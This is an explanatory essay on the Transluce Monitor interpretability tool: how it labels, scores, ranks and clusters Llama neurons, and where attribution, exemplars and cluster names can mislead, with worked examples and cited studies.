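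## Showing which concepts are active in a conversation

Transluce had to label every neuron in advance because Monitor is meant for unplanned questions. When someone chats with Llama, Monitor looks up the labels and ranks the neurons it lists.

### How Transluce made the descriptions

Choi and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a million conversations between people and chatbots and on a large sample of web pages. They used excerpts of up to 95 tokens, including Llama's standard preamble. For each neuron, they kept the excerpts with the highest positive activations and, separately, those with the most negative activations as exemplars for its two polarities.

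A language model called the explainer, a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, read 10 to 20 exemplars with the most active tokens marked and proposed a label. A different selection of exemplars often led to a different label, so the researchers collected 25 proposals for each polarity. For one neuron in the last layer, the proposals were as different as "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" and a list of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB".

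The researchers chose between the proposals with a second model, the simulator. As in the earlier GPT-4 method, it predicts each token's activation, from 0 to 10, using only the label and the text. A label's score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations *a* and the predicted ones *s*:

*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*s* − *s̄*) / √(Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*s* − *s̄*)²)

Here *ā* and *s̄* are the averages. Suppose a neuron's activations on "are due September first" are 0, 10, 6 and 0. Given the label "deadlines", the simulator might predict 0, 8, 8 and 0, which gives a correlation of 0.94. Given "months", it might predict 0, 0, 10 and 0, which gives 0.27, so "deadlines" would be the better label. For the last-layer neuron, the word fragments scored 0.86 and the technical terms 0.01.

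Each score is based on 25 excerpts that the explainer has not seen, the 20 with the strongest activations and 5 random ones. The database keeps the best-scoring label for each polarity. Labelling the whole model cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

### Scores against a human expert

To compare these labels with human ones, one of the researchers labelled 100 random neurons by hand. The researcher had scored best of four in a trial, could see the simulator's score, and wrote about three drafts per neuron. The automated labels scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55, and the automated label scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons. However, Choi and colleagues had trained the simulator on labels from a similar explainer, which could have favoured the automated labels, so they repeated the test with a larger Llama model that had no such training. The average fell to 0.38 for the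 automated labels and 0.34 for the human ones, and the automated label scored higher for 65 neurons.

Neither set of labels predicts activations very well. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a straight-line fit can account for, which is about 37 per cent for a score of 0.61 and 14 per cent for 0.38.

The score also almost never reveals that a label is too broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives the example of a neuron that is active on "2000" but is labelled "years 2000 and 2001". All its top exemplars contain "2000", so they fit the label. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that five random excerpts include one is only 0.5 per cent. The label can therefore get a nearly perfect score although half of it is wrong. In the same study's direct test of GPT-4's best-scoring labels for GPT-2 XL, the neurons were active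 on only 64 per cent of the text that fitted their labels, and only half of the text that activated the neurons fitted the labels. Transluce's scoring also relies on five random excerpts, and Choi and colleagues say that a metric based on precision would help.

The simulator is itself a language model, so a high score may reflect its skill at matching patterns rather than the quality of the label, as Feldhus and Kopf (2025) point out in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*. There is some evidence that such scores follow human judgement. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found a rank correlation of 0.60 between simulation scores and human ratings of labels for 81 sparse autoencoder features. But that simulator had no special training, whereas Choi and colleagues trained theirs and warn that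 it may have learned links between labels and activations that a person wouldn't see.

### Two ways to rank neurons

Monitor can rank neurons by activation or by attribution. Raw activations aren't comparable, because a value of 2 may be extreme for one neuron and ordinary for another. Monitor therefore divides each activation *e* by the neuron's 1 − 10⁻⁵ quantile *q*, the value it exceeds on only one token in 100,000:

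normalised activation = *e* / *q*

Attribution starts from a token that the user selects in the answer. If *z* is the natural logarithm of that token's probability,

attribution = *e* × ∂*z*/∂*e*

The second factor, the gradient, is the rate at which *z* changes when *e* changes slightly. Multiplying it by *e* estimates how much *z* would fall if the neuron's activation were zero.

The two rankings can disagree completely. In an invented example, Llama has answered "0" to the question about the rs in "berry" with a probability of 95 per cent, and the only alternative is "2". Each unit of a neuron's activation adds a fixed amount *w* to the score of "0" relative to "2", so the gradient is *w* × (1 − 0.95).

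| Neuron's label | *e* | *q* | Normalised activation | *w* | Attribution | Actual fall in *z* at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 3 | 3.75 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.017 |
| Counting letters | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | −1 | −0.05 | −0.032 |
| Currency | 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.67 |

The fruit neuron has the highest activation, as expected in a conversation about berries, but its attribution is the smallest in absolute value. The currency neuron's is the largest. The letter-counting neuron's attribution is negative, which means that it made the answer "0" less likely, so suppressing it would make the mistake more likely. Activation is the better starting point for seeing which concepts the model has detected in the conversation, but a reader who wants to know why it wrote "0" should start with attribution.

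### Where the gradient goes wrong

The last two columns agree for the fruit neuron but not for the currency neuron. The currency neuron's attribution of 0.15 implies that setting it to zero would lower the probability of "0" from 95 to 82 per cent, but the probability actually falls to 49 per cent. At 95 per cent, the probability has little room to rise, so *z* barely responds to small changes. Removing the neuron moves the model to a point where *z* responds much more strongly, which the gradient at the starting point doesn't measure.

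Researchers call the general method attribution patching: it estimates what would happen if they replaced an activation with another value, here zero. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, improve the estimate by including the curvature, or how fast the gradient itself changes. With *z*′ for the gradient and *z*″ for the curvature, the fall in *z* is approximately

*e* × *z*′ − ½ × *e*² × *z*″

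For the currency neuron, *z*″ is −1.5² × 0.95 × 0.05, or −0.107. The second term adds 0.21, bringing the estimate to 0.36 and the predicted probability to 66 per cent. This is closer, but the change is too large for one correction to capture. Zhang and Wang handle such cases by dividing the change into several smaller steps. They also divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate, and treat a component as unreliable if this ratio exceeds 0.3, as it does for the currency neuron, whose ratio is 1.4.

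Zhang and Wang's tests on real models mostly concern attention heads. On three tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, the average error for the five most important heads was between 20 and 53 per cent of the range of true effects. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution. Monitor's errors may be smaller because it measures neurons after their activation function, and Zhang and Wang found that the correction made little difference for such neurons. They inferred that the output depends almost linearly on those activations.

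An important neuron can also get a low attribution because its effects nearly cancel. Suppose it raises *z* by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the second effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found that attribution missed some neurons and attention components for this reason, and missed others because an attention weight had reached a level where small changes have no effect.

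They recommend using attribution only to decide what to test first, then intervening on the top candidates. Testing every activation is impractical because each test means running the model again, and even the short prompt about the late train, with its preamble, has sixteen million activations. Attribution estimates the effects of all of them with one forward and one backward pass. Testing the top fifty would take another fifty runs and show which of them have large effects, but it would miss any important neuron that attribution had ranked too low.

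### What the relevance filter hides

Monitor also filters out neurons that are unlikely to interest a user. Without a filter, neurons for punctuation and common word endings could easily fill the screen. Transluce built the filter by fine-tuning GPT-4o mini on about 1,000 examples labelled by hand as relevant or not.

The filter reduces clutter, but it relies on a few researchers' judgment of what is relevant. If a model miscounts the sentences in a paragraph, the neurons responsible might be those that activate on full stops, and a filter that treats punctuation as clutter would hide them. The filter can also remove a relevant neuron because its description is wrong. A user who finds nothing suspicious should therefore check the unfiltered neurons too.

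### When the top exemplars are unusual

A neuron that reaches its 1 − 10⁻⁵ quantile is very active, but its activations in the exemplars are even higher. About 1,000 of every 100 million tokens exceed that quantile, and the explainer receives only 10 to 20 excerpts from the very top. A neuron at a quarter of the quantile, like the currency neuron above, may be responding to something other than what the explainer described.

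Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from its highest activations in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set each neuron to zero and recorded how the classifier's accuracy and error changed on 50,000 photographs. The 15 photographs that activated a neuron most accounted for 0.26 per cent of its total effect on average, and the top tenth of photographs accounted for 31 per cent. One neuron activated strongly for snow and skiing and more weakly for dog-like animals.

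For language models, the choice of text also affects what a neuron appears to respond to. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a language model that Google released in 2018. Among questions from Quora, those that most activated one neuron were about the meaning of songs. The sentences that most activated it in one Wikipedia dataset began with dates, and those in novels described characters taking things out of a pocket or a briefcase. Across four collections of text, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

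They also replaced the neurons with random directions in BERT's activation space. Both annotators saw a pattern in the top ten sentences for 80 per cent of neurons and 82 per cent of random directions, but in only 14 per cent of randomly chosen sets of sentences. Sentences that lie close together in this space tend to be about similar things, so the top ten in almost any direction will seem to share a theme. The experiment covered only 25 neurons and 33 random directions and, unlike Monitor, used one vector per sentence from the final layer. It still shows that a shared theme in a neuron's top sentences is weak evidence that the neuron represents a concept.

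Transluce takes exemplars from both chats and web pages, so its labels depend less on one kind of text. However, the strongest exemplars for a neuron may still all come from web pages, even when the user wants to understand a chat.

Paulo and colleagues tried to address this by showing the explainer examples from across the activation range. The resulting labels worked better than labels from top examples for identifying text that activated a feature weakly, but worse for ruling out text that didn't activate it at all. Sampling equally from every level sometimes produced labels too broad to be useful.

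### Several meanings in one phrase

Some neurons have no single correct label. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write long explanations of a neuron's exemplars, split them into single conditions and group the similar ones. They then refined each group's label by checking its predictions against real activations. They found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in the four layers of Llama-3.1-8B they studied.

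That average probably overstates the problem for a typical neuron. The researchers selected the 200 neurons in each layer that were active most often, and these may well have more meanings than the rest. Some of the meanings also overlap. For one neuron, Transluce's method produced a label describing names of American cities, such as Corvallis and Rolla, in contexts that often mention a university. The researchers compared this with their own label, which has three parts: the word "Rolla", places known for an institution, and the names of any towns in the world. These parts are closer to three guesses at one concept than to three unrelated concepts.

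Splitting can also lose a meaning. For another neuron, one of the first explanations concerned words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", but the six final labels are all about code and symbols. A user who relied on those labels would not know that arithmetic might activate the neuron.

Sparse autoencoder features are supposed to avoid this problem, and Paulo and colleagues found that labels for features score much higher than labels for neurons. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that neurons work as well as sparse autoencoder features for tracing which units produced an output, and that no more of them are needed. A neuron can therefore be worth showing even if no short label describes it.

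### Causes and effects at other tokens

Exemplars mark the tokens on which a neuron is active, so explainers and readers tend to look for the cause at those tokens. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this locality bias in *ADAG*. They took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, collected 20 top exemplars for each activation sign, and used gradients to estimate how much each earlier token contributed to the activation. The preceding eight tokens accounted for most of the activation only in the first three layers. Neurons in later layers increasingly depended on text further back.

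Suppose a neuron is active on the word "it" whenever "it" refers to a train mentioned twenty tokens earlier. The explainer may well label this neuron "pronouns", because the exemplars include the mention of the train but mark only "it".

A neuron's effects can be just as distant. Arora and colleagues looked for the neuron in each layer that contributed most to predicting the correct next token. In the first layer, that neuron was active at an earlier token more than half the time. A Monitor user who looks only at the neurons active on the last word before a mistake may miss one that contributed to it from the start of the question. Attribution can find such a neuron because it measures how activations anywhere in the text affect a chosen output token. Arora and colleagues grouped neurons by function, using both where their activations come from and what they affect.

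### Good scores from untrained models

If a high score shows that a label describes something the model learned, labels for an untrained model should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers, trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations, and had a Llama model label the features. To score a label, the Llama model used it to judge whether the marked tokens in an excerpt had activated the feature.

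The random versions often scored about as well as the trained ones, especially in the larger models. Scores fell almost to chance only in another control, where the researchers gave a trained model a new random vector for every token, even when the same word appeared again.

A random network can get good scores because every occurrence of a word starts from the same vector, and the random layers preserve much of that regularity. For example, an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on "the", and the explainer can label it "the word *the*", which will predict the activations almost perfectly. The label accurately describes the input text, but it doesn't describe anything the model has learned.

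Heap and colleagues did find that features of the random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens in every layer, while features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety. This is what one would expect if those later features represented more abstract concepts. So a high score for "legal obligations" in a late layer is better evidence of learning than the same score for "the word *must*".

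The study tested autoencoder features and used a different score from Transluce's, so it doesn't show that neurons in a Llama model with random weights would reach 0.61. Choi and colleagues compared their labels with a human's and with labels from other prompts, but not with labels for a random model, so it is hard to say how much of the 0.61 reflects what Llama learned in training.

### What to show beside a label

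An interface can't correct most of these errors, but it can help users notice them. It should show the exemplars next to the label, since a user can often see within seconds that the label fits only some of them. Ideally the exemplars would come from several kinds of text, with chats and web pages shown separately, so that a neuron like the one in BERT would not appear to have only one meaning.

The sign of the activation also belongs there, clearly separate from the sign of the attribution. A neuron with a negative activation can still raise the probability of the answer, so a single unexplained minus sign could confuse users.

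A score helps only if users know what it measures, and they could easily mistake "0.61" for a 61 per cent chance that the label is right. Paulo and colleagues tested labels on ten examples from each tenth of the activation range, as well as on text that didn't activate the feature. With results like these, an interface could show, for example, that a label was right for nine of ten strong activations but only four of ten weak ones.

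The most useful addition would probably be a few excerpts in which the neuron was about as active as it is now. The invented currency neuron is at a quarter of its quantile. Its top exemplars might all mention rupees, while the excerpts at its current level contain only abbreviations such as "Dr" and "Mrs". The user would then have good reason to doubt that Llama was representing the concept of money.

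## Grouping active neurons and summarizing the groups

A filtered and ranked list can still contain dozens of neurons, many with nearly the same label. Monitor's AI linter clusters them, so it can show "Indian currency" once instead of in eight slightly different wordings. The commenter on Transluce's founding letter who solved the "berry" question had spent a while trying to debug letter-counting errors with sparse autoencoders, and specifically praised Monitor's clustering.

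Cluster names are further from the activations than neuron labels. A language model wrote each neuron label from exemplars, and the linter then uses language models to shorten the labels and name the clusters.

### From labels to clusters

The linter starts with GPT-4o mini, which shortens each active neuron's description to a few words. An embedding model then turns each short description into a vector. The linter compares two of these vectors, **a** and **b**, by their cosine similarity:

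cosine similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|)

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. "Indian cities" should score high with "Indian states" and low with "letters of the alphabet."

The linter starts with each neuron in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. It measures similarity by average linkage, which averages the similarity of all pairs of neurons with one from each cluster. It stops when every pair of clusters has an average similarity below 0.6. A language model then names each cluster and rates its coherence from 1 (most similar members) to 7. Monitor shows only clusters with at least three neurons and a rating of 3 or lower.

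Suppose five neurons are active on the question about "berry", and their shortened descriptions have these invented similarities:

| | Prices | Indian cities | Indian states | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian rupees | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Prices | | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Indian cities | | | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Indian states | | | | 0.15 |

The linter first merges cities with states, at a similarity of 0.80, and then rupees with prices, at 0.72. The average similarity between these two pairs is (0.62 + 0.56 + 0.40 + 0.38) / 4, or 0.49, so the linter stops merging. Neither pair has three members, so the user sees no cluster.

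With a threshold of 0.45, the two pairs would merge into a cluster of four, perhaps named "India and money", and the user would have the explanation about rupees. A different merging rule, single linkage, would merge the pairs even at 0.6, because it compares only the closest members of two clusters, and rupees and Indian cities score 0.62.

The shortening step can also change the clusters, even though the five activations stay the same. If GPT-4o mini had written "Indian terms" instead of "Indian rupees", that neuron's similarity might rise to 0.70 with cities and 0.66 with states, and fall to 0.50 with prices. At the original threshold, the linter would then show a cluster of three neurons named "India", with no mention of money.

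Activation or attribution determines which neurons make the list, but the linter clusters them using only the wording of their labels. A neuron that barely made the list therefore counts as much in the clustering as the strongest one.

### Grouping neurons by what they do

Two neurons labelled "currency" can have opposite effects on an answer, one making "0" more likely and the other making it less likely. Suppressing their cluster removes both effects, so the answer may hardly change. The user could wrongly conclude that currency had nothing to do with the mistake.

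Arora and colleagues designed ADAG partly to prevent such mixtures. For each neuron and prompt, ADAG computes two lists of numbers. One estimates how much each token of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation. The other estimates how much the neuron raised or lowered the scores of the five likeliest next tokens. ADAG takes the cosine similarity of two neurons' input lists, *a*, and of their output lists, *b*, sets any negative value to zero, and combines the two with a harmonic mean:

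similarity = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose two neurons both respond to "Rs", so that *a* is 0.9. If their effects are also alike, with *b* at 0.8, their combined similarity, the harmonic mean of *a* and *b*, is 0.85. If *b* is only 0.1, the combined similarity is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. If the neurons have opposite effects, *b* and the combined similarity are both zero, however similar their inputs are.

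ADAG averages this similarity over all the prompts in which both neurons mattered. It then applies spectral clustering, which treats the neurons as a network, with the similarities as link strengths, and divides it where the links are weak. The researchers choose the number of clusters by hand.

They compared several versions on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In the table, an opposing pair is two neurons in the same cluster whose effects have opposite signs on every candidate token. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when neurons are much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. Size variation is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean. Normalising reduces the weight of neurons with many strong links.

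| Method | Size variation, 64 clusters | Silhouette, 64 clusters | Opposing pairs, 16 clusters | Opposing pairs, 64 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, normalised (ADAG) | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Plain mean, negatives set to zero, normalised | 0.40 | 0.14 | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Plain mean, rescaled, normalised | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Harmonic mean, not normalised | 3.05 | 0.20 | 1.3% | 11.7% |
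| Plain mean, negatives set to zero, not normalised | 2.04 | 0.27 | 0.5% | 5.2% |
| Plain mean, rescaled, not normalised | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| K-means on the joined lists | 4.16 | 0.02 | 14.4% | 10.3% |
| Ward clustering on the joined lists | 5.18 | −0.05 | 14.6% | 12.4% |
| Standard spectral clustering on the joined lists | 7.12 | −0.18 | 20.2% | 22.5% |

ADAG's version nearly eliminates opposing pairs, while standard algorithms leave them at 10 to 23 per cent. But the measure is lenient, because two neurons that have opposite effects on four of the five tokens don't count as opposing. A silhouette score of 0.19 also means that many neurons are almost as close to a neighbouring cluster as to their own. Arora and colleagues did not test clustering by description, so it isn't known how often Monitor's clusters mix opposite effects. Monitor's clusters may well mix them more often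 than any method in the table, since neurons with matching descriptions can have opposite effects on the output.

On the Dallas question, Llama gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent. When Arora and colleagues set the cluster "Dallas Texas" to zero, this fell to 52.7 per cent, and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1 per cent. Setting the cluster "capital city first token" to zero made the model answer "Texas". They list 25 clusters for this question, and suppressing any one of 22 of them left "Austin" above 94 per cent. A display of all 25 would therefore mostly show clusters that have little effect individually.

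*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) also groups units without using labels. The method compares the contexts in which two features are active, weighted by how strongly. The distance between the features is the least work needed to turn one weighted set of contexts into the other. Suppose 70 per cent of one feature's weight is on prices and 30 per cent on abbreviations, while another feature's weight is evenly split between the two. If moving one unit of weight from prices to abbreviations takes one unit of work, the distance is 0.2. This would separate two features that share the label "currency" but respond to different text. However, the method uses only the contexts where each feature is most active, so like exemplars it misses moderate activations, and it doesn't measure how either feature affects the answer.

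### Letting a language model sort the descriptions

A language model can also group the units directly, without embeddings or a threshold. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tried this on graphs of the units that contributed to an answer. They used transcoder features from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. A transcoder is a separate network trained to imitate an MLP using only a few active units at a time. GPT-5 mini reads descriptions of the 50 most influential features and proposes clusters, then assigns the remaining features in batches. In a last pass, it merges, renames or drops clusters. Grouping a graph of 40 to 80 features this way costs about five cents, while a researcher would take one or two hours to do it by hand.

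They evaluated the clusters on 15 graphs that people had already annotated. A language model described each cluster, and a judge was given two tasks. In feature detection, the judge must pick which of ten feature descriptions belongs to the cluster. In text detection, it must pick the five of ten excerpts that activated the cluster's members.

| Clusters | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|
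| GPT-5 mini, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The machine-made clusters beat the human ones only when the judge compares descriptions, which GPT-5 mini also used to form its clusters. On actual text, the two kinds of cluster are equally good. A person who grouped two features because of their role in the calculation, despite their different descriptions, would lose points on the description task. That task also draws its wrong options from features outside any cluster. GPT-5 mini is instructed to leave out grammar and punctuation, which probably makes its own wrong options easier to reject.

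A harder test used 100 questions that, like the one about Dallas, require an intermediate step such as identifying Texas. GPT-5 mini produced a cluster for that step in 97 cases. In two others it missed a relevant feature, and in the last the graph contained no such feature. Patel and colleagues also confirmed that the clusters affected the answer. Suppressing them made the right capital less likely, and doubling them made it more likely.

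These are encouraging results for transcoder features, but Monitor uses neurons. When Patel and colleagues ran the same procedure on Gemma's MLP neurons, GPT-5 mini grouped only 21.6 per cent of them, compared with 60.2 per cent of the features. Part of the gap comes from the set-up, which kept about 148 neurons per graph but only 45 features so that the number of grouped units would be similar (32 and 27). The lower-ranked neurons may matter less. Even so, some clusters disappeared with neurons, such as the Vermont cluster that the features produced for the question about Burlington.

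GPT-5 mini is instructed to aim for a "cohesive attribution graph" that highlights the meaning of the prompt. A valid cluster should feel connected to at least one other, and features with no clear link to the prompt or output go into a category called "Ungrouped". Features for a different sense of a word in the prompt go into one general cluster. These rules are sensible for explaining how a model got from Dallas to Austin, but they could hide the explanation for the "berry" question, because rupees have no obvious place in a spelling task. An interface meant to expose spurious cues has to keep clusters that seem unrelated to the task.

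### Names that fit the words but not the neurons

A cluster's name can hide garbled descriptions from a reader who sees only the name. In ADAG, a language model named one cluster "North Carolina" as a summary of two longer descriptions. The first begins with the nonsense word "mustacheardownloader" and then lists Savannah, Birmingham, Burlington and Sioux. The second does mention North Carolina.

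The names also vary between runs. Two lists in the appendices to ADAG give different names to what appear to be the same clusters. One cluster is called "Los Angeles California" in the first list and "state tokens" in the second, and another changes from "Huntington state names" to "West North". During a conversation about California, a user would probably find "Los Angeles California" more revealing than "state tokens", although the neurons would be the same.

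Shortening a cluster's description can remove important information. When Arora and colleagues suppressed the cluster "not[southern capitals]", where "not" means that it makes such answers less likely, the probability of "Austin" rose from 96.5 to 98.4 per cent, as the name suggests. On a question whose answer is Atlanta, suppressing the same cluster lowered the probability of "Atlanta" to 26.6 per cent, while suppressing unrelated clusters, such as one about Jacksonville, left it at about 34 per cent. According to the longer description, the cluster also makes the names of states less likely, including Georgia, the model's leading wrong answer. This probably explains the drop, since suppressing the cluster raised the probability of "Georgia" more than that of "Atlanta".

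A cluster's name can even suggest the wrong direction for its effect. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt in which a hurried user with five pills left over from breakfast asks Llama what to take. Without intervention, 28 per cent of the answers gave harmful advice. The researchers then suppressed one cluster at a time.

| Cluster | Harmful answers when suppressed | Harmful answers when doubled |
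|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first cluster behaves as its name suggests, but the last two do the opposite. Removing "medication safety deflection" eliminated the harmful answers, and removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled their share. A user who relied on the names to make the model safer would have suppressed the wrong cluster. ADAG had already separated neurons with opposing effects, so a cluster can have a consistent effect and still get a misleading name.

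The name of a group tends to omit features that don't fit its theme. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) shows a map of sparse autoencoder features with a region named "Programming, glyphs, and emojis". According to its description, one feature in this region responds to file extensions and command-line keywords, but also to the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". A medical conversation could therefore activate the feature, and a summary based on the region would then report programming.

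A cluster can also be coherent without being informative. Patel and colleagues ran their procedure on about 200 additions and had a language model classify the names of the clusters. Only 12 of the 1,885 names described an arithmetic mechanism. Most described the digits and symbols in the text, and others were as vague as "digits and currency". Earlier research had found separate pathways for the exact last digit and the rough size of a sum, but the clusters revealed neither. Yet on a sample of 20 graphs, the clusters scored 87 per cent for feature detection, higher than the human clusters had scored on the other prompts. A rating like the linter's, which also measures how alike a cluster's members are, would presumably have accepted them.

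ADAG did find more meaningful clusters for addition, including one that is active mainly when the sum is near 40 or 140. For 18 + 24, however, Arora and colleagues could not change the model's top answer by suppressing or doubling any one cluster. Several mechanisms may produce the answer together, so removing one makes little difference. If so, a user cannot tell a cluster that contributes to the answer from one that has no effect, as turned out to be the case for a "climbing" cluster in Monitor.

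### Clusters that arise by chance

Some clusters would appear even if the active neurons had nothing in common. A made-up calculation gives an idea of how many. Suppose that 0.4 per cent of the 917,000 descriptions for Llama's neurons, or about 3,700, relate to the Bible, and that Monitor lists 100 neurons drawn at random. The chance that three or more of them have Bible labels is

1 − (0.996¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.004 × 0.996⁹⁹ + 4,950 × 0.004² × 0.996⁹⁸) = 0.008

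The terms in brackets are the chances of drawing none, one and two. A Bible cluster would arise by chance just under 1 per cent of the time, so it would seem too unlikely to be a coincidence.

But the linter would show a cluster whatever its theme. If the descriptions cover 100 themes of this size, it should find about 0.8 chance clusters per list, and roughly half of all lists would contain at least one. With 200 random neurons instead of 100, the chance of a cluster on each theme rises to 4.7 per cent, and the expected number of chance clusters rises to almost five. The coherence rating can't be used to filter them out, because three labels about the Bible really are similar.

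*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a famous case of the same mistake. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many small volumes of the brain without adjusting for their number. The paper reports a similar result for a BERT model with random weights, which had learned nothing. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some measurements of the model's internals correlated with whether the review was positive.

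The simplest correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Keeping the risk of any chance cluster across 100 themes to 5 per cent means allowing each theme a risk of at most 0.05 per cent. In the example above, four Bible neurons would just miss this limit, at 0.07 per cent, and five would easily meet it, at 0.006 per cent. A minimum of three neurons is too low when the list is long and the theme is common, but it may be fine for a rare theme. Raising the minimum for every theme would hide small clusters that are real.

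Actual lists aren't random draws. Neurons for related concepts tend to be active together, which is the reason for clustering them, and some neurons may be active in almost any conversation. If several of the "bible" neurons that Choi and colleagues saw active on non-biblical text respond to, for example, any number with a colon or a full stop, a Bible cluster will keep appearing for reasons unrelated to scripture. Correcting for the number of themes won't remove such a cluster, because it isn't due to chance.

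### Testing the remedies

A designer could run the linter on several hundred unrelated conversations and show how often each theme appears, which would help users recognise clusters that appear everywhere. If a Bible cluster appears in 30 per cent of those conversations, it is poor evidence about the present one, while a rupee cluster that appears in 0.1 per cent deserves a closer look. This is only a proposal for Monitor, based on the general argument in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that researchers should test explanations against explicit alternatives, such as the same analysis of a randomised network. According to that paper, such comparisons removed some false discoveries made with probes and substantially reduced the size of other effects.

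In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) group transcoder features by running several related prompts and recording where each feature is most active. They name one feature "Say (capital)" because it peaks just before "capital" in every prompt: on "is" in the prompt about Dallas, and also on "the" and "as" in the others. The Dallas prompt alone would suggest that the feature detects the word "is". They make every assignment using fixed rules, and a researcher can trace each one to the measurement behind it.

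Birardi and Paulo then tested the names by swapping states. They suppressed the clusters for one state, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model named the second state's capital. This worked for 72.8 per cent of 2,450 pairs of states. Random groups with the same number of features in the same layers succeeded in 0.7 per cent, and groups chosen for their influence on the answer in 4.2 per cent. They counted a swap as successful if any of seven combinations of clusters worked, and searched for a suitable strength, but they gave the random groups the same advantages. Success rates on other subjects ranged from 77.8 per cent for book authors (0 per cent for random groups) to 41.7 per cent for company founders (7.6 per cent) and 18.9 per cent for painters' first names (1.1 per cent).

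With Texas as the target, their clusters succeeded for 40 of the 49 other states, and human-made clusters succeeded for 38. The human clusters supplied only the Texas half of each swap, because nobody had annotated the other states. All these tests also depend on knowing the right answer and the steps that lead to it. For a spelling mistake involving rupees, a designer would first have to decide what counts as a successful swap.

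Showing how much a summary leaves out is easier, but a simple count of features can mislead. Birardi and Paulo's procedure placed 458 of the 1,182 features for the Dallas prompt into eight clusters, leaving 61 per cent ungrouped. Yet 53 per cent of the influence from the prompt to the answer passed through the grouped features. The human version grouped only 21 features into five clusters, and 30 per cent of the influence passed through them. Monitor could show a similar figure by dividing the total absolute attribution of the neurons in its clusters by the total for the whole list. If three rupee neurons account for 4 per cent of that total, the user should look at the rest before settling on an explanation. It is still unclear whether people would understand such a figure or change their minds because of it.

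Monitor links each cluster to its members and their exemplars, which lets users catch some of the worst names. Anyone who opened "North Carolina" would notice "mustacheardownloader" at once. Marcílio-Jr and Eler go further with Concept Explorer, a map of 36,864 features that users can explore from broad regions down to single features and their exemplars. Features that belong to no dense region appear as separate points, so unusual ones aren't grouped under "other". The researchers demonstrate the tool on one model and report no user tests. Even if the members of a cluster like "medication safety deflection" all had plausible labels, only an intervention would show that removing them makes the model safer.

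The labelling model should also be able to decline to name a group. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which clusters texts instead of neurons, has a language model name each cluster by what distinguishes it from everything outside, and allows it to answer "UNCLEAR". Evidence from genetics suggests this option can work. In *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2024) gave language models lists of genes and asked what the genes had in common. GPT-4 declined to name 87 per cent of the random lists, while Gemini Pro and Mixtral were falsely confident. A standard statistical test that corrects for multiple comparisons did about as well as GPT-4, finding nothing significant in 85 per cent of the random lists.

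When only half of the genes in a list belonged together, the statistical test usually still found a significant function, whereas GPT-4 became less confident. The same caution might help when naming a neuron cluster with a few members that don't fit. The experiment used genes and models that are now old, so a designer would need to repeat it with random sets of neuron labels and whichever model names the clusters. Even a model that is good at declining to name unrelated sets would still accept three Bible neurons that came together by chance.

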